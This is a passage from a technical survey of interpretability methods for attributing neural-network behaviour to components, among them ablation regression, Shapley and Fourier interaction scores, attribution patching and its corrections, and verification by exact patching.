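Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same halfway stop on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They computed head values for 67 grammatical constructions and found that related constructions often relied on similar heads. Removing the ten heads with the highest values, 7% of the total, substantially reduced accuracy on many constructions. Because these values also describe heads in a mostly intact model, a head that matters only after most of its substitutes are removed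 will score low.

### Regression on random ablations

Another approach is to ablate random sets and fit a formula that predicts the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For one input, they ablate many random sets of components, each containing the same fixed share of the total, and record the metric each time. They then choose a constant *b* and one score $w_j$ per component to minimise

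$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(b + \sum_j w_j z_{ij} - f_i\Big)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the metric in run *i*, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if component *j* was left in place in that run and 0 if it was ablated. The score $w_j$ estimates how much component *j* adds to the metric. Each run provides information about every component at once.

The components were filters or rows of weight matrices, and ablating one meant setting its weights to zero. The experiment on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, used 100,000 runs that each ablated 5% of the filters, or 1,136. The metric was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

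To test the scores, they ablated new random sets and compared the predicted metric with the measured one. With 5% of the filters ablated, the correlation was 0.65. Adding up the effects of removing each filter separately gave a correlation of only 0.34. In further tests, COAR still beat the alternatives with two to five times fewer runs, so its advantage did not come only from using more of them.

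The single-filter effects may be accurate for removing one filter at a time, but their sum poorly predicts the effect of removing 1,136 filters together. COAR's correlation of 0.65 also means that it explains only about 42% of the variance. Some of the rest must come from estimation error, since there were fewer than five runs per filter, and some from interactions that no sum of separate scores can represent.

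Shah and colleagues also tested the scores on a mechanism they had planted. They trained a classifier on images in which aeroplanes often appeared with a blue square, so that adding the square to other images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. They then used ten pairs of images, with and without the square, to select 25 components, about 1% of the total. Ablating these raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on images without it by at most one percentage point. This is good evidence that the selected components carried much of the square's effect, though it doesn't rule out other components that could do the same.

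### The ablation rate sets the answer

The share of components ablated in each run determines what the scores mean. If each component is ablated independently with probability *p*, the fitted score for component A is the average metric with A in place minus the average metric with A ablated.

In the OR case, the metric is always 1 with A in place. With A removed, it is 1 only if B remains, so it averages 1 − *p*. A's score is the difference, *p*. In the AND case, the metric averages 1 − *p* with A in place and is 0 without it, so the score is 1 − *p*. At a removal rate of 10%, the OR components score 0.1 each and the AND components 0.9 each. At 50%, they all score 0.5.

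COAR fixes the number of ablated components instead of removing each one independently, but with thousands of components the difference is negligible. Every method so far then fits on one scale:

| Method | Score of each OR component | Score of each AND component |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one component from the intact model | 0 | 1 |
| Regression, 5% ablated | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Regression, 10% ablated | 0.10 | 0.90 |
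| Random orders, stopped halfway | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Regression, 50% ablated | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restoring one component in the fully ablated model | 1 | 0 |

Each of these numbers is exact for the quantity it is meant to measure. The Shapley value averages a component's effect over all removal rates from 0 to 1. Regression at a 50% removal rate gives the Banzhaf value from game theory, which equals the Shapley value for two components but can differ for three or more.

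Low ablation rates give redundant components scores near zero. If three components can each do the job alone, removing one matters only when the other two are also removed. At a rate of 5%, each therefore scores 0.05², or 0.0025, although its Shapley value is one third. At high rates, the network may stop working. Inception-v3 fails after losing about 10% of its filters, so a regression at 50% would mostly compare broken networks.

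A researcher can get around this by ablating a large share of a small group, such as the heads in three layers, and leaving everything else alone. This does not detect redundancy between that group and the rest of the network.

The right rate depends on how the researcher will use the scores. A low rate suits someone who plans to edit a model by removing a few filters. Someone who suspects redundancy could run the regression at two rates and compare the scores. A score that rises with the rate suggests that other components can substitute for this one, while a score that falls suggests that this one depends on other components. A fall is weaker evidence than a rise, because damage to the rest of the network can also lower scores at high rates.

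### Measuring interactions

A more direct way to distinguish OR from AND is to estimate the interaction itself. One method treats the metric as a function of which components are present and computes its Fourier coefficients:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

Every set *T* of components has one coefficient. In both two-component cases, the coefficients for A alone and B alone are −1/4. The coefficient for the pair is −1/4 in the OR case and +1/4 in the AND case, so its sign distinguishes the two cases.

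A network with *n* components has 2ⁿ coefficients, but a few of them may account for most of its behaviour. *SPEX* (2025) exploits this with a sparse Fourier transform to find interactions among roughly 1,000 input features, such as the words of a long text, though it still needs tens of thousands of runs.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold for input features with *ProxySPEX*. They observed that when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of the same words usually do as well. Their method masks random sets of features, fits a series of small decision trees to the model's outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients without running the model again. Around 200 coefficients were enough to describe the fitted trees in the cases they examined. Simple formulas then convert the coefficients into Shapley values, Banzhaf values or interaction scores.

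The ProxySPEX paper also applied its method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers (96 heads) at a time, using the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history as the metric. To compare methods, it removed the heads that each method rated as dispensable. The models pruned with ProxySPEX answered more questions correctly than those pruned with a linear regression, and more than the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the effect in the last layers than in the early ones.

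Pruning is a useful test of whether interactions matter, since the linear regression cannot represent them, but it does not measure the error in any particular coefficient. Butler and colleagues also warn that the trees work less well when interactions among larger sets of components occur without interactions among smaller ones. In the extreme case where the metric depends only on whether an odd number of three components is present, every coefficient for one or two of them would be zero.

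If a group of heads is small enough, a researcher can measure every subset instead of estimating from a sample. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 subsets, replacing the outputs of ablated heads with their averages. Sampling a hundred random orders of the ten heads would have taken about as many runs and given only estimates.

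The exact results show how strongly a head's contribution depends on which of the others are present. For each head, there are 512 possible combinations of the other nine:

| Head | Contribution with the other nine ablated | Lowest contribution in any combination | Highest contribution in any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| Name mover 9.6 | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
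| Name mover 10.0 | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| S-inhibition 8.6 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| Induction 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that single patching nearly overlooks heads such as 9.9 and 10.0. This holds for their patch, which restores one head while the other nine stay ablated. A name mover predictably contributes little when the heads that direct its attention are missing. An ordinary sweep instead removes one head from the intact model, and Zhang and Nanda detected name movers with such sweeps when they used suitable prompts.

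Aghilar and colleagues also looked at pairs of heads. Cooperation was strongest between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads, and redundancy was strongest between the induction head and the duplicate-token head, which detect repeated names in different ways. The paper describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but its figures do not support this. Cooperation scored higher than redundancy both for pairs of name movers (0.27 and 0.17) and for pairs of S-inhibition heads (0.20 and 0.04).

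Pair scores can mislead when three components work together. In the paper's main example, the output depends on whether an odd number of three binary inputs equal 1. Replacing any one input with a random value makes both outputs equally likely, so no pair has any effect without the third input. Some interaction scores are zero for every pair. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and assign each 1/4 or −1/4, as if the pairs interacted by themselves. Aghilar and colleagues therefore prefer to report a component's lowest, isolated and highest contributions.

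Extremes are harder to estimate from a sample than averages. The lowest contribution among 50 sampled combinations will be higher than the true minimum unless the sample includes the combination that produces it. Measuring all 512 combinations removes this error.

An interaction score for a pair of components compares four runs: with neither component, with each one alone, and with both. If the researcher draws a new random set of other components for each run, differences between those sets can obscure the interaction. Using the same set in all four runs cancels most of this noise. Aghilar and colleagues had already measured every subset, so they could calculate the reduction in variance for all 45 pairs of heads. The variance fell by a factor of between 108 and 9,807, with a median of 886. In the example with three binary inputs, however, sharing the set increased the variance slightly.

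The random-order estimator already has part of this advantage, because it measures each component's contribution with the same other components present before and after its removal.

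## Estimating all effects from gradients

Sampling sets of components still takes thousands of runs. Attribution patching takes only three runs for any number of components, because it estimates the effects of patching from a gradient. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* presents it as a fast way to find components worth examining, and leaves confirmation to more rigorous methods.

### A linear approximation

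Take one component and treat the metric *m* as a function of its activation alone, with the input fixed. Let *a* be the activation on the clean input and δ the counterfactual activation minus *a*. A Taylor expansion around *a* gives the metric after patching:

$$m(a+\delta) = m(a) + \nabla m(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \dots$$

The gradient ∇*m* contains the rate at which the metric changes with each entry of the activation. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching drops everything after the gradient term, so the estimated effect is

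$$\hat I(n; x, x') = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}$$

with the gradient taken on the clean run. If a head's output is (1, 2) on the clean input and (0.5, 3) on the counterfactual, and the gradient is (0.8, −0.4), the estimate is −0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.4) = −0.8. Nanda works in the denoising direction, so he takes the gradient on the counterfactual run.

The method is fast because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation in one backward pass. Besides that pass, the researcher needs one forward pass on each input to get the activations. She can then estimate the effect of any component with a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

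A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes in total. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching is therefore about 30,000 times as fast. For the neurons of Chinchilla 70B, it would replace the ten-month sweep with about 0.04 seconds of computation at the same assumed speed.

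On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were close to the exact effects for head outputs, queries, keys and values, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. Layer normalisation is a likely reason. Suppose it divides a vector by its length, and a patch changes the vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both have length 1, so the output changes in the same way. The gradient at (1, 0) instead predicts an output of (1, 1), because a small change along the vector's own direction alters only its length, which the normalisation removes. The error is small when patching one head, which changes the residual stream only slightly, but it can be large when patching the whole stream, which can turn the vector in a new direction.

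### A weight that has stopped responding

The approximation can also fail for a single number. Suppose a patch changes one attention score and leaves the scores for all other positions alone. The softmax weight for that position is then a sigmoid function,

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *x* is the score minus a constant that depends on the other scores. Let *x* be 6 on the clean input and −6 on the counterfactual. The weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. But the slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by −12 gives an estimate of −0.03.

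Adding the second-order term helps a little. The second derivative at 6 is −0.00245, so the correction is ½ × 144 × (−0.00245) = −0.18, and the new estimate is −0.21. The slope and curvature both describe the sigmoid near 6, where it is almost flat, but nearly all of the weight's drop occurs around 0.

A better approach is to split the patch into equal steps, calculate the change from the gradient at the start of each step, and add up the results:

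| Number of steps | Gradient only | With a second-order correction at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| 2 | −1.51 | −1.56 |
| 3 | −0.85 | −0.87 |
| 4 | −1.03 | −1.04 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With two steps, the second gradient comes from the steepest point of the curve and applies to half the distance, so the estimate overshoots. With six steps, the gradients come from enough different parts of the curve that the estimate is almost right. The second-order correction adds little after the first row because the sigmoid's symmetry makes its curvatures on either side of 0 cancel.

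### Components that attribution patching misses

Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects in Pythia language models of up to 12 billion parameters. They focused mainly on important components that the estimates rank too low, because a researcher never checks a component that looks unimportant. If a component is ranked too high, she can find the error by patching it and measuring its exact effect.

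Many of the missed components in the 12-billion-parameter model were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed an attention weight. This is the failure in the sigmoid example, and Kramár and colleagues repair it by computing the patched attention weights exactly. They use the gradient only for the rest of the network:

$$\hat I_{\text{QK}} = (w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}$$

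Here *w* is the vector of attention weights. In the example, if the logit difference rises by 2 for each unit of attention, the repaired estimate is −0.995 × 2 = −1.99, while plain attribution patching gives −0.06. Repairing the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other failure occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is −1.00 and the indirect effect is +0.90, so the true total is −0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about −0.001, which is a hundred times too small.

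To counter this, Kramár and colleagues introduced *GradDrop*, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer each time. It then combines the absolute values of the *L* estimates, where *L* is the number of layers:

$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_{\ell}(n)\big|$$

Suppose the network has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of −1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives −0.001. The combined score is 1.01/11, or about 0.09. It is close to the true size of 0.10 only by coincidence, but it is now large enough to detect the component. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

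The evidence for cancellation is less complete than the evidence for saturation. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose ranks GradDrop corrected most and divided each one's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with a direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so its error must have another source, perhaps two indirect effects that cancel each other.

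AtP\* combines both repairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the query-and-key repair for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair, so averaging already reduces that problem. They tested how well the methods rank components, not whether the estimated effects have the right size.

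### Integrated gradients and edges

*Integrated gradients* is the limit of taking more and more steps. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the clean activation to the counterfactual one:

$$I = \int_0^1 \nabla m(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt$$

If only one head's activation changes along the path, this integral equals the head's patching effect. Approximating the integral with ten steps takes ten forward and ten backward passes, while patching the head takes one forward pass. For one head at a time, exact patching is therefore more accurate and takes less compute.

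The method saves computation when all components move along the path together, because each backward pass then gives gradients for all of them. EAP-IG uses this idea to estimate the importance of edges. It extends *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy used in 2023 to find circuits automatically. EAP multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at a later component's input. EAP-IG averages this gradient over several points, where every component's activation is a mixture of its clean and counterfactual values.

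In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) timed both methods on the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. For 100 examples, EAP took 1.6 seconds and a version of EAP-IG took 4.9. Exact patching would need 32,491 runs for each example.

Moving all activations together also changes the quantity being estimated. Take the AND and OR cases again, with heads A and B in the same layer, whose activations *a* and *b* both go from 1 on the clean input to 0 on the counterfactual. The AND metric is *ab*, and its gradient with respect to *a* is *b*. If only *a* moves, *b* stays at 1 and A's effect is −1. If both move, *b* averages ½ along the path and A's effect is −½. The OR metric is *a* + *b* − *ab*, and its gradient with respect to *a* is 1 − *b*, so A's effect is 0 if only *a* moves and −½ if both move.

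Apart from the sign, the joint path gives the two heads their Shapley values. So EAP-IG can detect a redundant head that single patching misses, but it can't distinguish redundancy from cooperation. When an EAP-IG score differs from the effect of a single patch, part of the difference may not be an error.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same amount of compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that works backwards from the output and divides it among the components of each layer. *RelP* computes these coefficients with the usual backward pass, but treats certain quantities as constants, including the divisor in layer normalisation. Fixing that divisor gives the right answer in the example with (1, 0) and (0, 1).

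RelP treats the nonlinear function in an MLP block similarly. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input *x* by a number Φ(*x*) that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* grows. RelP keeps Φ(*x*) fixed at its clean value. Suppose a patch changes *x* from −1 to 1. GELU's output rises from −0.16 to 0.84, a change of +1.00. GELU's slope at −1 is slightly negative, so attribution patching estimates a change of −0.17. RelP uses Φ(−1) = 0.16 as the slope and estimates +0.32, which is too small but has the right sign.

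Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names swap roles. The table gives the correlation with exact patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
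| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP is better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and narrowly worse in the other, attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The gains are largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The experiments used no special rule for attention, so RelP does not correct for saturated attention weights. On Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model tested, RelP's best correlation is 0.62, which explains less than 40% of the variance.

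Estimates can also correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. The correlation would be 1 even if every estimate were half the true value. A high correlation is good enough for ranking components, but not for reporting how much each one contributes.

The same paper compared RelP with integrated gradients for finding circuits made of learned features in Pythia-70M. The circuits were for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those found with ten steps of integrated gradients, though RelP needs only one backward pass.

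### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang try to estimate the error of attribution patching directly. The Taylor expansion gives the error, which is the true effect minus the estimate, as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6}\,L_3\,\|\delta\|^3$$

where Φ(δ) is the remainder (unrelated to the Φ in GELU) and *L*₃ limits how fast the curvature can change along the path. The full Hessian would be far too large to compute for a big activation, but the formula requires only the product *H*δ. The researcher gets it by calculating the gradient, multiplying it by δ, and differentiating the result in one more backward pass. Adding ½δᵀ*H*δ to the original estimate removes the leading part of the error.

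The same term provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a *reliability score* as its size relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat I|}$$

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. In the sigmoid example, the score is 0.177/0.030, or about 6. In a test on heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. The flagged group included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the group had errors that large.

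The reliability score can also miss a bad estimate. If a patch moves the sigmoid's input from 0 to 6, the output actually changes by 0.50, but the gradient estimate is 1.50. The score is zero because the sigmoid's curvature at 0 is zero.

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the downstream network responds, and much less from nonlinearity at the patched component itself. In three model families, the curvature of the metric with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

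This comparison is weaker than it looks. If a neuron turns its input *z* into an output *h* = *f*(*z*), the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{dm}{dh}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2m}{dh^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The neuron's own curvature *f″* is multiplied by the downstream gradient *dm/dh* before it affects the metric. Zhang and Wang's local correction, ½*f″*(*z*)δ², omits that factor, so its failure doesn't show that local curvature is unimportant.

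Their other measurements suggest that it matters a lot for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% when they patched the input to a neuron's nonlinear function and 4.3% when they patched its output. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. The true effect is the same either way, since the input affects the rest of the network only through the output. A researcher can therefore avoid most of this error by working with neuron outputs, as Kramár and colleagues did. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang patched the output, which comes after the softmax, so any error there must arise downstream. Their results therefore don't contradict those on saturated attention, which concern queries and keys.

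### Correcting in several steps

Adding only the second-order correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose a patch changes the sigmoid's input from 2 to −6. The true change is −0.88, and the plain gradient happens to give a good estimate of −0.84. The second-order correction adds −2.56, for a total of −3.40, although an attention weight cannot change by more than 1. The error arises because the correction assumes that the curve's sharp bend at 2 continues all the way to −6.

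Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into *K* steps and correct each one, as in the last column of the sigmoid table. This divides the limit on the remaining error by *K*². They tested the method on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. The following table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. It leaves out Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task, for which they give results for only two methods.

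| Task and model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps, each corrected | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
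| Greater-than, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For the factual prompts, the model supplies a well-known fact, and the counterfactual replaces one token with a random one.

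On IOI, the five-step method removed most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. Such errors can hide important heads when searching for circuits. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, for example, has the seventh-largest true effect on the task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, while a single correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold for flagging. Correcting only the flagged heads can save most of the extra computation. With a threshold of 0.1, this gave 97% of the improvement on the GPT-2 task for 28% of the computation.

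The factual results are harder to explain, because the errors remained between 32% and 64% after five corrected steps and integrated gradients did no better. On IOI in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35, although its estimate should approach the exact effect with more steps. Zhang and Wang do not explain this. Either the metric changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimates and the exact effects measured slightly different things.

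The comparison of compute also needs care. Zhang and Wang count both the five-step method and ten steps of integrated gradients as ten backward passes per head. Yet they ran only the five-step method on the two largest models, where they estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days on one GPU for each task. They explain the difference by saying that one product *H*δ can cover all heads at once, with each head's correction taken from its own entries.

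However, a product for all heads at once also includes the interactions between them. In the AND case, the plain gradient already gives the exact effect of patching A alone, −1, and the joint product would wrongly change it to −0.5. To avoid these interactions, a researcher has to compute a separate product for each head, which takes longer than patching the head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, and Zhang and Wang needed those exact effects anyway to measure the errors. Gradient methods are much easier to justify for neurons and edges, which are far more numerous.

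### Two robot-control models

The experiments so far used language models and short prompts. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested attribution patching on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions, for example by replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then estimated how much each layer's attention output affected the model's error against a recorded demonstration, and patched some of the layers exactly.

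The estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the estimates for π0.5 were too small. When the instructions reversed a direction, the gradient estimates for four of its layers were slightly positive, at 0.0002 to 0.0013, while exact patching found strongly negative effects.

Even without the reversed directions, the correlation for π0.5 was only 0.097 and the rank correlation was 0.251, so reversed directions were not the only problem. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear interactions build up over the layers between the patch and the output, and that reversed directions may push some layers past a threshold, but they did not test either idea. The two models differ in many respects, so the result does not show how to predict when the gradient will work on a third model.

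### Why more prompts may not help

The gradient estimates for the robots came from 10,000 sampled time steps, so random variation between inputs is unlikely to explain the errors for π0.5. Head 4.11's estimate of 0.174 was also an average, over 50 prompts. In both cases, the approximation seems to fail in much the same way on many inputs.

For example, suppose the input to a sigmoid changes from 5 to −5 on a third of the prompts, from 6 to −6 on another third, and from 7 to −7 on the rest. The true changes in its output average −0.99, but the gradient estimates average −0.04. The estimate is far too small on every prompt, so most of the error is bias, and averaging over more prompts of the same kind will not remove it.

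Some errors vary from prompt to prompt, as Kramár and colleagues found for cancellation, and averaging can reduce them. Taking absolute values before averaging keeps real effects of opposite sign from cancelling, but it does the same for errors. If a component has no effect but its estimates are always either +0.2 or −0.2, it scores 0.2 however many prompts the researcher adds.

A researcher who patches some components exactly to detect bias can also use those measurements to correct the other estimates or to bound the size of any missed effect.

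## Spending a limited number of exact measurements

Suppose a researcher has gradient estimates for all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and enough computing time to measure 256 of them exactly by patching. If she patches the 256 with the largest estimates, she gets exact values for the neurons that seem to matter most, but learns little about the other 14,080. If she patches 256 at random, she learns how far off the estimates typically are, but she can expect to measure only 1.8% of the important neurons. She could also choose some of the 256 by largest estimate and the rest at random.

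### Verifying by rank

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to estimate each component's effect. They then patch the components in descending order of estimated effect size to measure their effects exactly, a step they call verification. Overestimating a component's effect wastes one exact measurement, but underestimating it may put the component so low in the order that the researcher stops before reaching it.

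In Zhang and Wang's IOI test on GPT-2 small, the 20 heads with the largest gradient estimates included 19 of the 20 with the largest true effects. The missing head, 4.11, ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by estimate. Verifying the true top seven by patching heads in order of their estimates therefore takes at least 27 patches, compared with seven if the ranking were perfect.

Kramár and colleagues measure the cost of a method in the same way. They count the forward passes it takes to compute the estimates and then work down the list until the *K* components with the largest true effects have all had their turn. If this cost is $C_K$, a method's overall score is

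$$\text{relative cost} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\,\ln\frac{C_K}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right)$$

A perfect ranking that required no computation would score 1. With the weights 1/*K*, the search for the top 10 to 100 components counts about as much toward the score as the search for the top 100 to 1,000.

### Search methods without gradients

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with three methods that patch many components at once. All three assume that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects.

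*Subsampling* patches random sets, with each component joining a set with probability *p*. A component's estimate is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. If components interact only in pairs, the expected value of this estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat I(n)] = I(n) + p\sum_{n'\neq n}\sigma_{nn'}$$

where $\sigma_{nn'}$ is the difference between the effect of patching *n* and *n′* together and the sum of their separate effects. Shapley sampling deliberately includes such interactions, but here the target quantity is the effect of patching one component alone, so they count as bias. A small *p* reduces the bias but also means that fewer runs contain any given component. Kramár and colleagues used values of 1% and 3% because larger ones did worse.

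*Blocks* divides the components into fixed random groups, patches each group as a whole, and then patches the members of the groups with the largest effects one by one. With 10,000 components in groups of 100, it takes 100 patches to measure the groups and up to 100 more to search the group with the largest effect. *Hierarchical* search splits the groups repeatedly. If it divides each group into three and only one of the 10,000 components has any effect, it finds that component in about 27 patches. Both methods can fail when effects within a group cancel, such as +0.5 and −0.5, because the group then appears to have no effect and the search leaves it until last.

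The comparison used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and measured the negative log probability of the correct next token. The components were either single neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, each at a single token position. Some tests used one pair of prompts, such as a pair whose answers are the countries of Barcelona and Beijing. Others averaged over 120 IOI pairs or 100 pairs that call for "a" or "an".

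Attribution patching clearly outperformed the three grouping methods, which outperformed patching in random order. If anything, the comparison favoured the grouping methods, because Kramár and colleagues tuned the group sizes and sampling rates to minimise the computation needed, whereas attribution patching has nothing to tune. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages, which suggests that it does not need carefully matched prompts to produce a useful ranking.

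AtP\*, their improved version, found the largest effects with even less compute and ranked only a small minority of the important components too low. However, its extra backward passes add a fixed amount of compute at the start, which isn't worthwhile if there is little for them to correct. AtP\* also did notably worse on IOI in the denoising direction, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for this.

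They did not test whole layers, where the gradient is likely to be less accurate. A researcher can usually patch every layer exactly, but a long prompt may have too many combinations of layer and token position. In that case, they suggest using blocks for a single pair of prompts and subsampling for many pairs. Subsampling can draw a new pair for every run, while the grouping methods must repeat their search on each pair.

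### Patching random sets of the unverified components

A researcher who has verified the top of the list doesn't know what she missed further down. To address this, Kramár and colleagues set aside the top components, for example the first 1,024, and apply subsampling to the rest. For each remaining component, they test the hypothesis that its effect is at least θ. If they can reject this hypothesis for every component, they conclude that no missed effect is as large as θ. They look for the smallest θ that lets them draw this conclusion.

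For a single component, the smallest θ is

$$\theta_n = |\bar\imath_+ - \bar\imath_-| + t^{*}\sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{n_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{n_-}}$$

Here $\bar\imath_+$ is the average effect of the sets that contain the component, $s_+$ is the standard deviation of those effects, and $n_+$ is the number of such sets. The symbols with a minus sign refer to the sets without the component. The factor $t^{*}$ comes from Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups whose variances may differ. It is about 1.66 at 95% confidence in the following example.

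Suppose the researcher makes 10,000 runs with *p* = 1%, so about 100 of them include a given neuron. The average effect is 0.03 with the neuron and 0.01 without it, and the standard deviation is 0.2 in both groups. The standard error of the difference is then 0.020, and the neuron's limit is 0.02 + 1.66 × 0.020 = 0.053.

The bound for the whole layer is the largest of the individual limits. With about 13,000 neurons left, chance will produce some differences of around four standard errors, or 0.08. The bound would therefore exceed 0.1 even if none of the neurons had any effect, and halving it would take about four times as many runs. The test needs no further adjustment for the number of neurons, because the bound can be wrong only if the test fails for a neuron whose effect exceeds it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

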